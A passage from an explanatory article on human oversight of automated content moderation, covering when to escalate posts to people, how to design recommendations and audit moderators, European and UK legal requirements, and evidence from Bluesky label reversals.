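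The method picked out the more disputed item 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a simple count of the five versions' votes and 61% for one version's stated confidence. The gain over counting votes is modest, and a platform would have to generate five explanations for every post. It could save money by using the method only on topics where it expects disputes.

Finding contested posts doesn't necessarily reduce the harm from errors, however. When Yadav counted a missed violation as five times as harmful as a wrongful removal, escalating the most disputed comments reduced harm no more than escalating comments at random. The 50% row in the table shows why. If half the raters consider a comment toxic, and the platform treats this as a 50% chance of violation, it should remove the comment without review.

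Escalating the model's least confident verdicts reduced costs, but partly by coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity so much that a score of 50% corresponded to about 24% of raters judging a post toxic, close to the 17% at which removal became the better choice. A platform that corrected the scores but kept escalating those nearest 50% would lose this advantage. It should instead escalate the posts whose corrected scores are nearest the point where the best action changes.

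A platform therefore needs to handle serious mistakes and contested posts separately. A moderator who can read the thread can often correct a mistake. One moderator's verdict on a contested post would only add another opinion, so the post should go to whoever has authority over the rule, perhaps advised by a jury of the kind Gordon and colleagues propose.

### Recommendations designed for the people who use them

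When a moderator makes the final decision, the most accurate recommendation isn't always the most useful one. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with an online game in which 1,083 people each made hiring decisions on 25 imaginary applicants. Players knew which job each applicant wanted, but the algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

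One version of the algorithm gave the recommendation most likely to be right for all applicants of a given type. It recommended hiring type E applicants. Another version assumed that players would hire every engineer, so it considered only the other applicants. Most type E applicants in that group were bad, so it recommended against hiring them. Anyone who followed this second version blindly would have rejected good engineers.

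| Help with the decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The recommendation most likely to be right overall | 76.2% |
| The recommendation designed for non-engineers | 81.6% |
| The best algorithm deciding alone | 76.0% |

People did best with the version designed for non-engineers because they tended to ignore it when they knew better. McLaughlin and Spiess also tried versions that gave no recommendation for some types. These did better than the ordinary algorithm, but not better than the version for non-engineers.

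This was unusually easy in the game, because the designers knew exactly what the players knew and the players could see a chart of how job, personality and quality were related. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations misunderstood something about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were unclear in that group.

A platform could apply the idea to a forum whose moderators reliably recognise banter between regulars. If they approve it whatever the software recommends, the platform can tune the software for accuracy on newcomers' posts. But the same recommendations would do harm if they were given to the moderator in India who removed every highlighted word. Before designing recommendations around moderators' overrides, a platform has to find out when moderators override the software in practice.

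### How to organise the review

Moderators can record a verdict before they see the software's answer. This is worth trying because a single wrong suggestion misled people in Sekwenz's experiment. Pesenti and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people's answers on deferred cases shifted towards the model's prediction when they saw it. A platform also needs verdicts that the software hasn't influenced to run the swap test.

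But people can stick to their first judgement, as the radiologists did in Campagner's knee-scan example. The platform shouldn't automatically treat either the moderator's first judgement or the recommendation as final. It could hide the recommendation on a random selection of posts, then compare the final decisions with those on similar posts where moderators saw it.

Reviewers can also answer separate questions before giving an overall verdict. For the football fan's message, they might ask whether the two users know each other, whether the recipient objected and whether the sender has threatened anyone before. The strongest support for this approach comes from the Hodgkin's study, where the doctors' separate observations were more useful than their overall ratings. Kahneman's structured interviews offer weaker support.

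The choice of questions matters. Yadav's model gave useful signals for predicting disagreement when asked about six types of toxicity, but not when asked about sarcasm, coded language or whether the comment targeted a person, though these seem just as relevant. The experiment tested a machine, not human moderators, and didn't assess whether verdicts were correct. Still, a platform should check that answers to its questions are related to sound reference verdicts before it makes every moderator fill in the form.

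How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose two moderators with the error rates in the first example independently review posts with a 20% chance of violation, and a third decides when they disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, the expected loss falls from 0.32 to about 0.17, and the average post needs about 2.3 reviews. Each extra review therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the first review. A platform with few moderators should usually give more posts a first review and keep second reviews for decisions with serious consequences, such as closing an account.

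The saving disappears if all three moderators misunderstand the same slang, and it shrinks if the second moderator can see the first one's verdict.

Written reasons help other people check a decision and apply it to the next similar case, and they can reveal what the data left out, as the advisers' notes did at Georgia State. But skilled people, like the neonatal nurses, can't always give reasons. A platform that rejected every unexplained verdict would lose some good ones, and it might teach moderators to invent respectable reasons. The platform would keep more of the useful information if it asked for a short note on what the moderator noticed and accepted "I can't say" as an answer. It could then check whether the unexplained verdicts turn out to be right.

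Practice without feedback won't necessarily help. In the galaxy experiment, people were no more accurate after 150 images than at the start. Platforms can provide feedback by giving moderators posts with known verdicts and telling them soon afterwards which cues mattered. Platforms can also use these posts to detect drift, and could use them to balance a queue that contains too many violations. When a post involves a disputed fact, its verdict needs to be based on outside evidence.

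Finally, a platform should audit each moderator's overrides separately, because the study of bail judges found lasting differences in whose overrides helped. How often a moderator's overrides need to be right depends on the harm each kind of error does. If wrongly keeping a post does four times as much harm as wrongly removing one, a moderator who restores posts the software would have removed must be right at least four times in five to avoid doing more harm than good, while one who removes posts the software would have kept needs to be right only one time in five.

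Small audits are often misleading. A moderator whose restorations are right 70% of the time, which is below the break-even point, has about a 24% chance of scoring 80% or better on 20 audited cases, but only about a 2% chance on 100. The audit should also include decisions where the moderator agreed with the software, because otherwise the safest way to get a good score is never to disagree.

### What the law requires

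European law requires human review of some automated decisions but sets few standards for the quality of that review. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Removing one joke would probably not be significant enough to qualify, though closing an account that someone depends on for a living might be.

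The EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to moderation more directly, requires platforms above a certain size to let users complain about moderation decisions. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide those complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Software can still make the first decision. The same rule covers complaints from people who reported a post that the platform then left up.

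Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes into more detail about oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the Act doesn't list ordinary content moderation among them. The Act originally applied these duties to most listed high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so organisations with high-risk systems need to check which date applies.

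The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of Article 22 to allow significant automated decisions in more cases, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as information about health or religion. People must still be able to learn about such a decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and a reviewer just clicking "agree" shouldn't count as meaningful involvement.

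Words such as "qualified" and "meaningful" address Green's worry about token oversight, but none of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum error rate.

### What appeals and reversals reveal

Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can see when it withdraws one. Singh and colleagues counted 206,724 withdrawn labels on posts in 2025, fewer than 2% of those Bluesky had applied. Most of the withdrawn labels were for sexual content and nudity, which software usually labels. For posts labelled rude or intolerant, the median time between the post and the withdrawal was 12 to 15 days, by which time the discussion was probably over.

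Many labels can be wrong even when few are reversed. The researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves and disagreed with 10% of the labels in the mostly automated categories and 25% in the mostly human ones. Applying their results to the number of labels in each category gives very roughly 490,000 questionable labels, more than twice as many as Bluesky withdrew.

This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only about 111 posts per category. The researchers also read each post without its thread, which makes replies much harder to judge. They disagreed with about half of the "rude" labels, and nearly all of those were on replies. Bluesky's moderators may have had good reasons that the researchers couldn't see, so the figures don't show that software labels posts more accurately than people do.

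The count also includes every withdrawal, whether or not anybody appealed. Judging an appeals system requires knowing how many users appealed, how many succeeded and how often an independent check found the new decision correct. If 60% of appeals on a platform succeed, the platform may be making many mistakes, or its users may appeal only when the mistake is obvious.

A duty to review complaints can help only when somebody complains. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, the researchers found 17 harmful ones in the categories that people normally label, and Bluesky had labelled none of them. Its moderators mostly see posts that users report, so a threat in a small group may never reach them. Random checks of labelled and unlabelled posts would find mistakes that nobody had challenged.

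In October 2026, as part of a project on moderation with language models, the Oversight Board asked for public comments on how platforms should route posts and escalate them to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. The resulting report will offer guidance to all companies, not just Meta. The Board has also called for independent oversight and more open data while Meta makes the change. For human review, the most useful data would include how often reviewers changed the software's decision and how often an independent check found that they were right.
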